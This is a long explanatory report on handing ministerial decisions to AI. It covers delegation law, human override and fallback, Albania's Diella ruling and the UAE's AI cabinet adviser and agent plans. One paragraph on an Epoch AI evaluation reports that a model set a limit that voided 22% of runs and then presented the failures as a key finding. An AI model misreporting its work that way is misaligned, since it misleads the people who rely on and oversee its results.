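# Delegating ministerial decisions to AI models: who decides, who can override, and who answers

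## How ministers decide, and what it means to hand a decision to a model

A minister is a member of a government who usually runs a department, such as health or immigration. A ministerial determination is a decision that a law or the constitution gives a minister the power to make, such as who may build on a field, who may stay in the country, or which firm wins a public contract. Officials have long done most of the work behind these decisions. Some governments now give part of that work to AI, and a few let AI complete it.

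"Model" here means an AI system that produces a recommendation, text or a decision from the data it receives. An automated decision takes legal effect without a person deciding the individual case. Most difficulties with automated decisions in government come from rules about who holds a power and who answers for its use, and these rules are much older than computers.

### Where the power comes from

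Ministers need a source for each power they use, and cannot act just because something seems sensible. The source may be a written constitution, a statute or, in some countries, executive power inherited from a monarch. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional document. Its constitution grew out of common law (the law that judges develop case by case), statutes, conventions and practice, as the UK Supreme Court (2019) explained when it ruled on the prime minister's suspension of Parliament. A statute's text sets the limits of the powers it grants, but no document does this for the inherited powers, which British lawyers call the prerogative, so judges have to work out their limits. They have done so since at least 1611, when a court held that the king had only the prerogative that the law allowed him.

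A statute also names who holds the power. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, Miller writes as the ombudsman of New South Wales, who investigates complaints against the Australian state's agencies. He starts from the premise that a legislature can give a function only to a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a public corporation, so it cannot give one to software. If a legislature rewrites a law so that a machine does what an official used to do, he argues, the official acquires a new function, which is to design, install and maintain the machine. On this view, a person is still accountable, but for the system rather than for each case.

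### From file to signature

Under an imaginary flood-relief law, every household in a declared flood zone gets £500 if it applies within 90 days. The minister may pay more if the household would otherwise suffer serious hardship. A family asks for £8,000.

Officials first check the address, inspect the damage, ask about insurance and savings, and let the family respond to anything that counts against it. Then they write to the minister with the facts, the legal test, the options and usually a recommendation. The UK Government's *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, requires ministers to give "fair consideration and due weight" to civil servants' advice but does not require them to follow it. The minister decides, signs, and sends the family a letter.

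Whether that letter must give reasons depends on the case. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in his lecture *AI and Public Law* that British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Statutes often require reasons, though, and courts will infer a duty to give them where fairness requires it. For example, judges once held that a home secretary who fixed a prisoner's term had to show "how his mind is working". Courts are also wary of reasons that a department produces only after someone has sued. If the family thinks the decision is wrong, it may be able to appeal, complain to an ombudsman or go to court.

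Miller groups the legal requirements for these decisions under four headings: proper authorisation, fair procedure, proper assessment of the material, and adequate records. A signature is weak evidence of proper assessment. In several Australian immigration cases, federal judges compared when the decision-maker received the file with when the decision was made. Sometimes the gap was too short for anyone to have read the papers, and the court overturned the decision because nobody had really exercised the power. In another case, a minister lost for failing to exercise a power personally. Officials may draft the reasons, but the minister has to consider the material and reach a view. Miller does not present these as AI cases, but the same test seems to apply to a minister who approves a model's output without reading the file.

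### Fixed rules and discretion

The £500 payment follows a fixed rule. The address and the date of the application determine the answer, so two competent officials should always agree on it. The larger payment calls for discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes by judgment. Two careful ministers could look at the same family and disagree about what "serious hardship" means or how much money would relieve it.

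Legislatures leave discretion in a law because they cannot foresee every case. Miller concludes that a legislature that chose not to fix a rule has also forbidden the official to fix one. The flood minister may adopt a policy of paying no more than £5,000, but must still listen to a family with an unusual reason for needing more. Refusing to listen would make the decision unlawful, and lawyers call it "fettering" the discretion. A model that applied the cap to everyone would fetter the discretion, and so would an official who accepted the model's figure every time.

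Miller concludes that, on current Australian authority, agencies cannot fully automate discretionary decisions. Sales thinks it may be unlawful under British law to use a system for discretionary decisions without oversight by the person who holds the power. He says the doctrine may limit AI to helping, for instance by flagging files that need a closer look. He also doubts that AI is yet suited to evaluative questions such as whether someone is "of good character".

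One argument for using a model is consistency. British judges increasingly treat the consistent application of a policy as part of good administration, and in some circumstances a person has a right to a decision under the policy that the government has adopted. An official with thousands of files cannot check each one against all the earlier ones, but a computer system can. The strength of the objection that models are too rigid depends largely on whether a given model detects unusual cases. That is an empirical matter, and models may well improve. A better model would weaken this objection, but it would not address the objection that the statute gave the choice to somebody else.

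Fixed rules are safer to automate, but someone still has to translate the law into code, and Miller expects mistakes in that translation to remain the most common source of unlawful automated conduct. An official who misreads the 90-day limit gets some files wrong, while the same mistake in code gets every such file wrong, and no single family is likely to notice it.

### Passing a power on

No minister could read every flood claim, so others must decide some of them. Delegation is the lawful transfer of a power to someone else, who then exercises it. Sub-delegation means passing on a power that was itself delegated. The law presumes this is forbidden unless a statute allows it. Britain also has the Carltona principle, under which a decision an official makes in a minister's name is legally the minister's own. Sales warns departments not to assume that any of these rules cover machines, because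 a statute that lets a minister delegate to an official does not obviously let the minister delegate to software.

Taking advice is different from delegating. A minister may rely heavily on an expert as long as the expert does not dictate the result. Sales cites a home secretary who broke this rule by acting as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. A minister who does this gives the power away without a legally recognised transfer, and the person who actually makes the choice has no authority to make it.

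### Answering to parliament and answering to a court

Much of ministers' accountability rests on constitutional conventions, which are rules of political practice that office-holders treat as binding although courts do not enforce them. Under the convention of individual ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to parliament for the department's acts. According to *Ministerial accountability*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, this means that ministers explain what happened, put it right or apologise, and in serious cases resign.

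In the classic British example, the Crichel Down affair of 1954, the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' unfair treatment of a landowner, although he had known nothing of what they did. Practice has often been less strict since. In summer 2020, school-leaving grades that the exams regulator had calculated with an algorithm caused an outcry. The heads of the regulator and of the education department's civil service left under government pressure, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed. Parliament can do little about such an outcome directly. Even a vote of no confidence in a single minister has no formal effect, and the prime minister decides whether the minister stays.

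Collective responsibility is the convention that all members of a cabinet defend its decisions and keep or lose office together. A minister who argued against a policy in private must support it in public or leave. The prime minister enforces this convention too, usually by inviting a minister to resign, and can dismiss one who refuses. The Institute for Government again cites Williamson, whom Theresa May sacked as defence secretary in 2019 because she believed he had leaked from a security meeting, which he denied.

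In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Judges look at whether the minister had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and stayed within the range of reasonable answers. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court relied on Lord Diplock's older formula that ministers answer to Parliament for efficiency and policy, and to a court for the lawfulness of what they do. Neither kind of accountability replaces the other. If the flood family gets too little because the scheme is ungenerous, its remedy is political, but if the reason is that nobody considered its case, a court can set the decision aside, and it is no defence that Parliament has already asked the minister about it.

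### Why governments want models, and what models can do

Governments are attracted to AI partly because it could speed up decisions. According to a British press release that Sales quotes, a typical housing development application runs to 4,000 pages and takes up to 18 months from submission to approval. Welfare and immigration departments handle so many cases that small savings on each add up, and applicants also benefit from quicker answers. Software can apply a policy consistently and keep a log of what it did. Governments also hope it will reduce corruption in public tenders, where an official who picks the winner can take bribes. In a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which Sales also cites, 70% of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it.

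How well models do such work is a separate question. The research group Epoch AI graded leading models on its own staff's tasks, by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking scheme. Every piece of work in the test would have been sent back for revision or refused. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that were open-ended or called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding. But Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time.

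Epoch's work is research and graphic design, so this is only loose evidence about benefit claims or permits. Still, the split between defined and open-ended tasks looks a lot like the one between fixed rules and discretion.

### Four degrees of handing over

"Using AI to decide" covers very different arrangements. In the flood scheme there could be four:

1. The model informs. It summarises the family's file or finds similar past claims, and a person works out the answer.
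2. The model recommends. It proposes £6,200, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
3. The model decides unless a person objects. It sets £6,200, and the money goes out after five days if no official steps in.
4. The model decides alone. The payment or refusal takes effect at once, and a person looks at it only if the family complains.

The big legal step is from a model that recommends to one that decides unless someone objects, because the model's decision then takes effect if officials do nothing, whereas a recommendation has no effect until an official acts on it. Sales uses common terms for the human's role. A human "in the loop" actively decides with AI as an aid, which may raise no great problem of legal power. If the human is "over the loop", taking no part in individual cases, or is left out altogether, Sales says the public body must first ask whether it has the legal power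 to decide this way.

A recommendation can become something close to a decision even if the rules stay the same. An official who has to clear 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it (automation bias). Sales would therefore look for a person who exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered the relevant data. Miller would check whether the official has enough time and uses it, and whether the office culture encourages people to question the tool's output.

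In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) doubts that even a conscientious reviewer is enough. By the time a recommendation reaches an official, someone has already chosen what the system should optimise, which data count and how to trade one aim against another. In the flood scheme, an engineer may have decided that savings weigh twice as heavily as damage, and the minister who signs each payment never sees that choice. Santoro wants elected officials to authorise such trade-offs before a system goes into use. His main example is a hypothetical city whose systems set their own intermediate goals, and his argument is strongest for such systems. It is weaker for a tool that only summarises a file, although a summary can leave things out too.

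### Override, fallback and tie-break

People can keep a part in these arrangements in several ways, which policy documents often run together under "human oversight".

An override is a person's power to replace a model's output with another decision. For example, a working model proposes paying a family £6,200, but the official pays £8,000 because the daughter needs equipment that the form had no box for. To do this, the official needs legal authority, software that accepts a different figure, and enough information to see that the first figure was wrong.

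A fallback is the procedure that takes over when a model is suspended, fails or may not be used. An official who can override the model on every screen may still have no fallback. If a court ruled the flood model unlawful, families would still be applying the next day. Sales expects that judges may allow time to repair an expensive and generally effective system rather than make the department scrap it. But a department cannot count on that, so it needs staff who still know how to assess a claim by hand.

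A tie-break is a rule for settling a decision when the deciders disagree or are evenly split. Two models might value the family's claim at £2,000 and £8,000, or a committee of ministers might split four to four over the scheme's budget. The rule might give the decision to the chair, a senior minister or another model, or the claim might fail by default. A person named in the rule can use this power only when the others disagree.

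## Albania's Diella: can an AI system be a minister?

Miller assumes that only a legal person can hold a public function, which would mean that no government can make software a minister. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that he had made an AI system, Diella, a minister. The opposition challenged the appointment in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the case in October 2026 without finding the appointment constitutional. The judges' reasons still answer much of the question of whether a program can hold office, and they imply that the appointment amounts to much less than Rama announced.

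### From web assistant to "virtual minister"

The Albanian government first launched Diella in January 2025 as an AI-powered assistant on e-Albania, the official portal for public documents and services, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature*. The name means "sun" in Albanian, and its avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

Rama gave it a new role on 12 September 2025, while forming his fourth government. CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025) quotes him describing Diella as a cabinet member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually". Diella was to handle public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. Rama said that the AI would take all decisions on tenders and that this would make them "100 per cent corruption-free". The promise also mattered abroad,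 because corruption in government contracts is a major obstacle to Albania's entry into the European Union, as Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania’s AI-Generated Minister* notes.

President Bajram Begaj gave the arrangement legal form in two decrees. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister. Decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that each decree contains a clause making the prime minister also responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister of artificial intelligence, "Diella". Most of the later court case concerns the wording of that clause, which uses the word "minister" but gives the responsibilities to Rama.

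Journalists mostly treated the decrees as an appointment. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described 16 ministries and a separate virtual ministry, headed by an AI "minister", to oversee public procurement. A month later, the German broadcaster DW called Diella "officially" a cabinet minister in an article republished in Vox News' *DW* (2025). The opposition objected to the arrangement from the start.

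The week after the announcement, Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he justified this by saying the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities, and that he tied the address to his own speaking time. Deputies then watched a video in which the avatar said it was hurt at being called unconstitutional for not being human, and warned that the real danger to constitutions came from the inhumane decisions of people in power. Dawn noted that it was unclear how the video was made or where the speech came from.

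That uncertainty matters more than the theatre. Deputies can interrupt a minister, ask a follow-up question and come back the next week to compare the answers, but they can do none of this with a video. If a person in Rama's office wrote the speech, that person addressed parliament anonymously. Rama's justification was that the avatar appeared on his time because he was the one with the responsibilities, and this fits the text of the decrees better than the title of minister does.

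### What Diella does in tenders

Taken literally, Rama promised the most complete form of delegation, in which the model decides alone. The Constitutional Court later described a much more limited role. According to Radio Nacional's account of the judgment, Diella is a tool for processing data faster and more efficiently in procurement and tendering procedures, to prevent unlawful acts. That sounds like a model that informs officials, or at most makes recommendations. But the judges were interpreting two decrees, not examining a tender, so their description is better evidence of the platform's intended use than of what it has done.

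There is little evidence that Diella has been used. More than a year after the announcement, the long press accounts of the judgment do not mention a single contract that Diella awarded, a bid that it scored, or an official who disagreed with its output. The claims that an AI now runs Albanian procurement and that it has cleaned procurement up therefore both have little support.

The court wrote that responsibility for anything done through AI always stays with the public body or official to whom the law gives the power. So whichever public body had the legal power to award a contract before the decrees still has it. The court did not examine whether officials in that body read the bids or simply accept a ranking, so it is less clear who takes the final decision in practice.

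Suppose a town wants a new bridge and six firms bid. A model could read all six bids in full, apply the same marking scheme to each, and flag a certificate that does not match the public register. Nobody could bribe it. This would be an improvement on a tired evaluation committee, and a much bigger one on a corrupt committee. But an official who wants a friend's firm to win could act before any bids arrive, by requiring five years' experience with a type of steel that only that firm uses. The model would then score the bids correctly and give the friend's firm top marks. The official could also approve generous extra payments during construction, after the firm has won. Even a perfect scoring model would therefore leave tenders well short of 100 per cent corruption-free.

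Using software to judge tenders would also give the people who configure it an opportunity to favour bidders. Santoro's worry about choices that engineers make before a system goes into use applies especially to tenders, because whoever sets the weights for price, experience and delivery time can favour a bidder in every competition at once. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that the project has led to lawsuits and to corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. These investigations do not prove guilt or show that anyone tampered with the system. They do weaken the claim that software makes a tender clean, since the public then has to trust the people who build and configure it. The dispute over the avatar's likeness is less relevant, because it concerns rights in a person's image and its outcome would not affect who may award a contract.

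### Three routes to review, all closed

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party brought the constitutional case. They asked the court to strike out only the clauses about Diella, so a victory would have left Rama and his human ministers in office. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the Constitution nor any law. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports the party's view that only parliament could create a structure of ministerial rank. The deputies also alleged a breach of the separation of powers and of the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

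The court sent the case to a plenary session in November 2025, considered it on the basis of the documents on 26 May 2026, and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the court's announcement from that day. The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. The judges compared the request with three kinds of case that article 131 of the Constitution allows them to hear, and found that it fitted none.

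In abstract review, the court can examine whether a normative act is compatible with the Constitution. A normative act lays down a general rule for an open class of people and situations. In the imaginary flood scheme, the rule that every household in a declared zone gets £500 is normative, while a letter putting a particular official in charge of the scheme is not. The judges found that the Diella clauses were not normative because they address one identified person, the newly appointed prime minister, and set no general rule. The court therefore could not review them in this way.

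The judges also wrote that the wording was not in itself an "autonomous and sufficient" legal basis for creating new powers, duties or structures, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes them. This defeated the deputies, but it also limited the government. If the clauses create no powers, Rama cannot rely on them as authority for Diella to decide tenders and would need to find that authority in another law.

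This step is somewhat awkward, because the parties disagreed about whether the president had created a new structure, and the court answered that question while explaining why it could not hear the case. The court did not need to answer it, because an instruction to one named person is not a general rule, whatever else it may do.

The court can also settle conflicts over which branch of the state holds a power. On this question, the judges partly sided with the deputies. They accepted that a dispute can exist even if the institutions involved deny it, because the test is how one institution's act affects another's constitutional sphere. They also accepted that the complaint that the president had interfered with the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament might be such a dispute.

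The 39 deputies lacked standing, meaning the right to bring this particular case. A group of at least a fifth of the deputies may bring certain cases to the court, and the 39 applied as such a group. But in a dispute between powers, the applicant must be a party to the conflict or suffer direct harm from it. The judges found that the deputies had not identified any constitutional power of their own as a group that the decrees had infringed; any power the president might have taken from parliament belonged to parliament as a whole.

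The logic is orthodox, but the practical result is troubling. The institutions that might have had standing to sue, because the president had supposedly invaded their powers, were the prime minister, his cabinet and a parliament in which his party has a majority, and all of them were content. Rama does use the court when he feels that someone has trespassed on the government's powers, as he did over a suspended minister in a case that ended in an evenly split vote, according to 24 Ore's *Gjykata Kushtetuese lë në fuqi pezullimin e Belinda Ballukut*. But he had no reason to challenge a clause that he wanted, and the people who did have a reason lacked standing.

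**Eligibility for office.** Finally, the court can check whether the holder of a constitutional office, including a minister, was eligible for it or holds another post that is incompatible with it. The deputies argued that Diella failed the criteria for a minister. The judges replied that there was no office-holder to check because the decrees, whatever terms the president had used, did not appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers or any other constitutional body.

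They also gave a reason based on what Diella is. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report based on the Albanian state news agency's account, quotes the passage at length. They described the virtual minister as an AI program without physical form. They reasoned that it is not a natural person with legal capacity and the capacity to act independently, so it has no rights of its own in civil or administrative dealings, and the rules on eligibility and incompatibility do not apply to it. They added that it has no ministry, because a ministry in law has an organisational structure, its own assets and legal responsibility for its actions.

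The argument from the text is the stronger of the two, because if nobody appointed Diella, there is no appointment to review. The argument from legal personality, taken alone, would have consequences that the judges presumably did not intend. If a president expressly decreed that a bronze statue was minister of culture, the eligibility rules would not apply to the statue, because it has no legal personality, and the court could not use them to strike out the decree. The better reading of the ruling is therefore that it depends on the wording of these decrees. The court has not yet decided what would happen if a future decree did purport to appoint a program.

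### What the court decided, and what it only remarked

The court's holding in the Diella case, meaning the reasoning on which the result depends, is narrow. The court found that the clauses are not normative, that a fifth of the deputies cannot bring this kind of dispute between powers, and that there is no constitutional office-holder whose eligibility it could check. The judges said expressly that there was no room to examine the merits of the deputies' claims.

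So the court did not find the appointment constitutional. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, a report from Bosnia's Serb entity, states this explicitly. The point is easy to miss because the decrees remain in force and "court rejects challenge to AI minister" sounds like approval. 24 Ore claimed in its headline that creating the platform was within the prime minister's powers, but its article reports no such finding.

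The court's general remarks will probably interest other governments more. The court first noted that it had never taken a position on AI. It then wrote that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality. Powers come from the Constitution and statutes, and belong to the bodies and officials named there. Miller reached a similar starting point from Australian law.

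The judges also set conditions for using AI in the exercise of public power. Such use requires a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights, duties or legal interests. Institutions must ensure human and institutional supervision, cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, and safeguards against discrimination and algorithmic bias. They must be able to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised the data. An office that holds a power cannot use the technology to avoid responsibility.

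The court's remarks come close to rejecting Rama's promise. An AI that takes "all decisions" on tenders would replace the power of the bodies that award contracts, and the court wrote that a tool cannot do this. An AI that helps those bodies would be acceptable if a proper legal framework supported it. The remarks leave it unclear whether parliament could pass a law that allows automated awards and names an official who answers for them. The demand for a clear legal framework suggests that legislation could permit a good deal, but the insistence that no tool may replace a power suggests that even such a law might not be enough.

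The conditions are also incomplete, because a power to suspend the system is not a power to override one of its decisions. If Diella misread a certificate and ranked the wrong firm first for the bridge, suspension would be a clumsy remedy, and the court tied suspension to manipulated or compromised data, which would not cover a misread certificate. "Human supervision" might include the authority to award the contract to another firm, but it might also mean a monthly report on error rates. The published summaries of the remarks also don't mention a fallback for tenders interrupted by a suspension.

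The Constitutional Court did not need its remarks about AI systems to decide the case, so it is hard to say how much weight they will carry. Still, an Albanian ministry planning such a system would be unwise to ignore them, and a firm that lost a tender because of a model's ranking would quote them.

### The dissent: a minister must be a person

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have examined the merits and struck out the clauses as unconstitutional. According to 24 Ore's summary of their opinion, they argued that an AI system cannot exercise the constitutional function of a minister, which requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised, and rejected the view that it was only a political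 choice or a matter of image.

The claim about persons seems right regardless of how capable the system is. Political and legal responsibility work because a minister has something to lose, such as a career, a reputation or liberty. A prime minister can switch Diella off, but this is maintenance rather than a penalty. A much better model would choose better bridges but would still have no career to lose. The objection does not apply to an AI adviser seated in a cabinet, as in the United Arab Emirates, because an adviser has no power to decide.

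Giving a program legal personality would not satisfy the dissenters, who asked for a natural person. Miller accepts that a legislature may give functions to a public corporation, but on the dissenters' view even that corporation could not sit in a cabinet. It is also hard to imagine what it would mean for a corporation to resign on principle. Parliament could perhaps make a program a legal person, as the law already does with companies, which can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. But a company has human directors who choose what it does and money that a court can take.

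The dissent is weaker in moving from "a program cannot be a minister" to "these clauses are unconstitutional". The majority agreed that Diella is not a minister, but the judges disagreed over whether the president had tried to make it one. The majority read the clause as giving Rama a task and using an odd name for the system he has to run. The dissenters held that "minister" has a legal meaning, so a president may not use it in a decree merely as a label.

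On the text alone, the majority has the stronger argument. Rama is a natural person, he holds the responsibilities, and parliament can question him about them. But the dissenters had a point about how responsibility works in practice. Normally two people answer for a portfolio: the minister who runs it, and the prime minister who can dismiss that minister. With Diella, only the prime minister answers for it, and he also has the rest of the government to answer for and has told the public that an AI takes the decisions. If a tender goes wrong, he can say that the system ranked the bids. Given the court's remarks, that excuse would not hold in law, but it would be up to parliament to reject it politically, and he has a majority there.

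### The concurrence: too much reasoning

Another judge, whom Radio Nacional does not name, agreed that the case should fail but objected to the majority's reasoning. This judge would have rejected the case solely because the clauses were individual and not normative. The judge thought the court should not have ruled on a dispute between powers or on anyone's eligibility, because the deputies had not asked it to.

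The objection relies on the principle of *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"), which allows judges to apply the correct legal rule even if the parties cited the wrong one. According to the concurring judge, it does not allow them to change what the case is about. The judge also saw a danger for later applicants. Under *res judicata*, parties cannot reopen a matter that a court has already decided, so a ruling on questions that nobody raised may shut out people who would have argued them properly.

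This is only partly fair. The deputies did complain that the president had invaded other institutions' powers and that Diella failed the criteria for a minister. Even if they never asked for those two types of proceeding by name, their complaint raised the substance of both, and the majority could say it was looking for any route by which the complaint might succeed. If the majority had stopped after the first route, the deputies might have brought the same complaint again under another heading and waited another year.

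The warning about the future is harder to dismiss. The majority ruled out all three routes in the court's first case on AI, without evidence about what the system does. Its finding that eligibility rules do not apply to a program is the most likely to cause trouble, because a later government could cite it to defend a much bolder decree. By the concurring judge's standard, the general remarks on AI were presumably unnecessary too, though they restrict the government more than any other part of the judgment.

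None of this should stop a firm that loses a tender from going to court, because it would be challenging the award of one contract, not the decrees. The firm could probably ask an ordinary court whether the public body that signed the contract had made the choice itself. The judges would need to know what Diella's output was, who read it, and whether that person could have chosen another bidder. That evidence was missing from the constitutional case.

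## The United Arab Emirates: an AI adviser in the cabinet and services run by AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, has made an AI system an adviser to its cabinet, without the minister's title that Albania gave Diella. The adviser apparently has no power to decide anything. The UAE also plans to move half of its federal services to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves rather than only answering questions. These agents may decide a great deal, and the country has no elected parliament that can remove the cabinet.

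### An adviser that sits with ministers

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the adviser on 20 June 2025, along with a cabinet reshuffle. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be "an advisory member" of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also sit on the Ministerial Development Council, which reviews proposals for the cabinet, and on the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice.

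Sheikh Mohammed did not say whether the system would vote. An advisory member of a board normally sees the papers, analyses the proposals and speaks before the decision, but does not vote. If the health minister proposed a fee for emergency visits, the system could estimate how many low-paid workers would stay away, find an earlier cabinet decision that capped such fees, and recommend an exemption. The ministers could ignore the recommendation, so this counts as advice unless they approve whatever the system recommends without scrutiny.

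It is unclear whether the system started on time. Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated web page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an advisory member. But on 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved the "launch and rollout" of a "Cabinet AI Advisor", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, which does not mention the earlier system. The new adviser may be the working version of the earlier system, eight months late, or a second system.

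The September announcement describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and compare the proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities. They use an approved set of sources. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) explains that they also link each topic to past cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on it. After the meeting, they monitor how ministers carry out the decisions.

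This monitoring could give the adviser more influence than a vote would. If a minister rejects a recommendation and the programme then runs late, the same system will have recorded both, so some ministers will find it safer to agree. The strength of this effect depends on who can read the monitoring reports, which the government has not announced.

Giving the adviser a seat on many bodies also creates a problem. If the 2025 plan takes full effect, one system will advise the agency that drafts a proposal, the council that reviews it and the cabinet that decides. If the system overestimates the revenue from the emergency fee, it could repeat the mistake at all three stages, and the matching estimates could look like independent confirmation.

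The cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions, "supported by agentic AI technologies and the Cabinet AI advisor", to keep work going and decide quickly. The system may only be software that drafts and files a decision after ministers have agreed on it. It could also let the cabinet decide between meetings based on a recommendation. If silence counted as consent, this would be close to letting a model decide unless someone objects. The Arabic text in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026) does not make clear which the cabinet meant.

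The announcements do not cover who built the adviser, who approves its sources, whether anyone keeps a record of its recommendations or how often ministers follow them. *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists nine companies that will train federal staff in a related project, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Presight. This is not evidence that any of them supplies the cabinet's adviser.

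Cabinet papers are secret in most countries, so some of this silence is normal. Still, the appointment of a human adviser leaves a fuller public record. The government published Federal Decree 13 of 2026 (UAE Legislation, *مرسوم اتحادي رقم (13) لسنة 2026*, 2026), which makes Huda Al Hashimi an adviser in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs with the rank of minister. The president issued it with the cabinet's approval, citing the constitution and a 1972 law on ministers' powers, and ordered its publication in the official gazette. The announcement of the AI member mentions no decree.

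### Half of government services in two years

Sheikh Mohammed announced the larger plan on 23 April 2026. By April 2028, half of the federal government's work was to run on agentic AI that carries out tasks and takes decisions by itself, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", which, taken literally, means that a model decides alone.

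Later official wording is milder. In August, Al Hashimi stated the principle as "Human leads, AI enables", according to the Indian news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" in half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

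Part of the difference comes from translation. The official Arabic term for agentic AI means something like "assistant AI". In Al Bayan's *محمد القرقاوي*, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the cabinet affairs minister who runs the project, compares an agent to an extra employee who does the tasks you set. But he also says that agents can carry out whole chains of tasks on their own, so the Arabic term does not rule out automated decisions.

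The 50% target is also vague. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the government can reach it if it counts AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. On that count, an agent that fills in a form might matter as much as one that refuses a permit. Roushdy thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The strategy's aim of improving the "quality and accuracy" of government output by 90% is even harder to interpret. If officials now get 95 files in 100 right, no system can be 90% more accurate, though one could remove 90% of the errors.

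Most of the work so far has been preparation. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services, including services for residents, and told each ministry to form a team under its minister, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Al Gergawi's ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that the first phase consisted mainly of building skills and surveying services, and that the ministries' own projects were still waiting for the next phase in September. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that people will use to request services starting in March 2027. None of these announcements includes the number of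 decisions agents have made.

### A residence permit, step by step

Mira will first focus on health care, education, and issuing and renewing work permits and passports, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The government has not explained how an agent would make a decision in any of these services, so the renewal example below is invented. It uses what the government has announced, including Mira and the policies under which ministries share data and treat digital records as the official source.

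A welder's residence permit runs out in 30 days.

1. He tells Mira in Hindi that he wants to renew it. Mira checks his identity and opens an application.
2. An agent fetches his passport details, job contract and health insurance from other ministries' records.
3. It compares them with the rules, which require a valid passport, a current employer and continuous insurance.
4. His employer merged with another firm last month and filed the change in a format that the agent misreads. The agent finds a contract with a company that no longer exists.
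5. It concludes that he has no job, and refuses.
6. The refusal enters the shared record. Other agents act on it, and his insurance ends.

Officials could intervene in advance by deciding which conflicts between records an agent may resolve. At step 4, they could have the agent send the file to an officer, who would phone the employer. They could let approvals go out automatically but require an officer to decide every refusal at step 5. Or they could wait for the welder to appeal after step 6, when he may already be in the country illegally.

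Having officers decide the refusals looks like the best use of their time. If 95 applications in 100 are straightforward, officers read five files instead of 100, and these are the files where a mistake hurts the applicant most. Because of automation bias, they would still need time to check the agent's reasons, and someone would have to check a sample of the approvals. An officer who overrode a refusal would also have to correct the company record, or the welder would get his permit this year and be refused for the same reason next time.

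### The case for the plan

The strategy's target is to cut the time government operations take by at least half. For the welder, a correct answer in two minutes would be much better than one in two weeks, and he could ask for it in his own language. Agents could also apply the same rules in every office, which would leave less room for favours. Experts interviewed in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) think that speed and predictability could become an economic advantage for the country.

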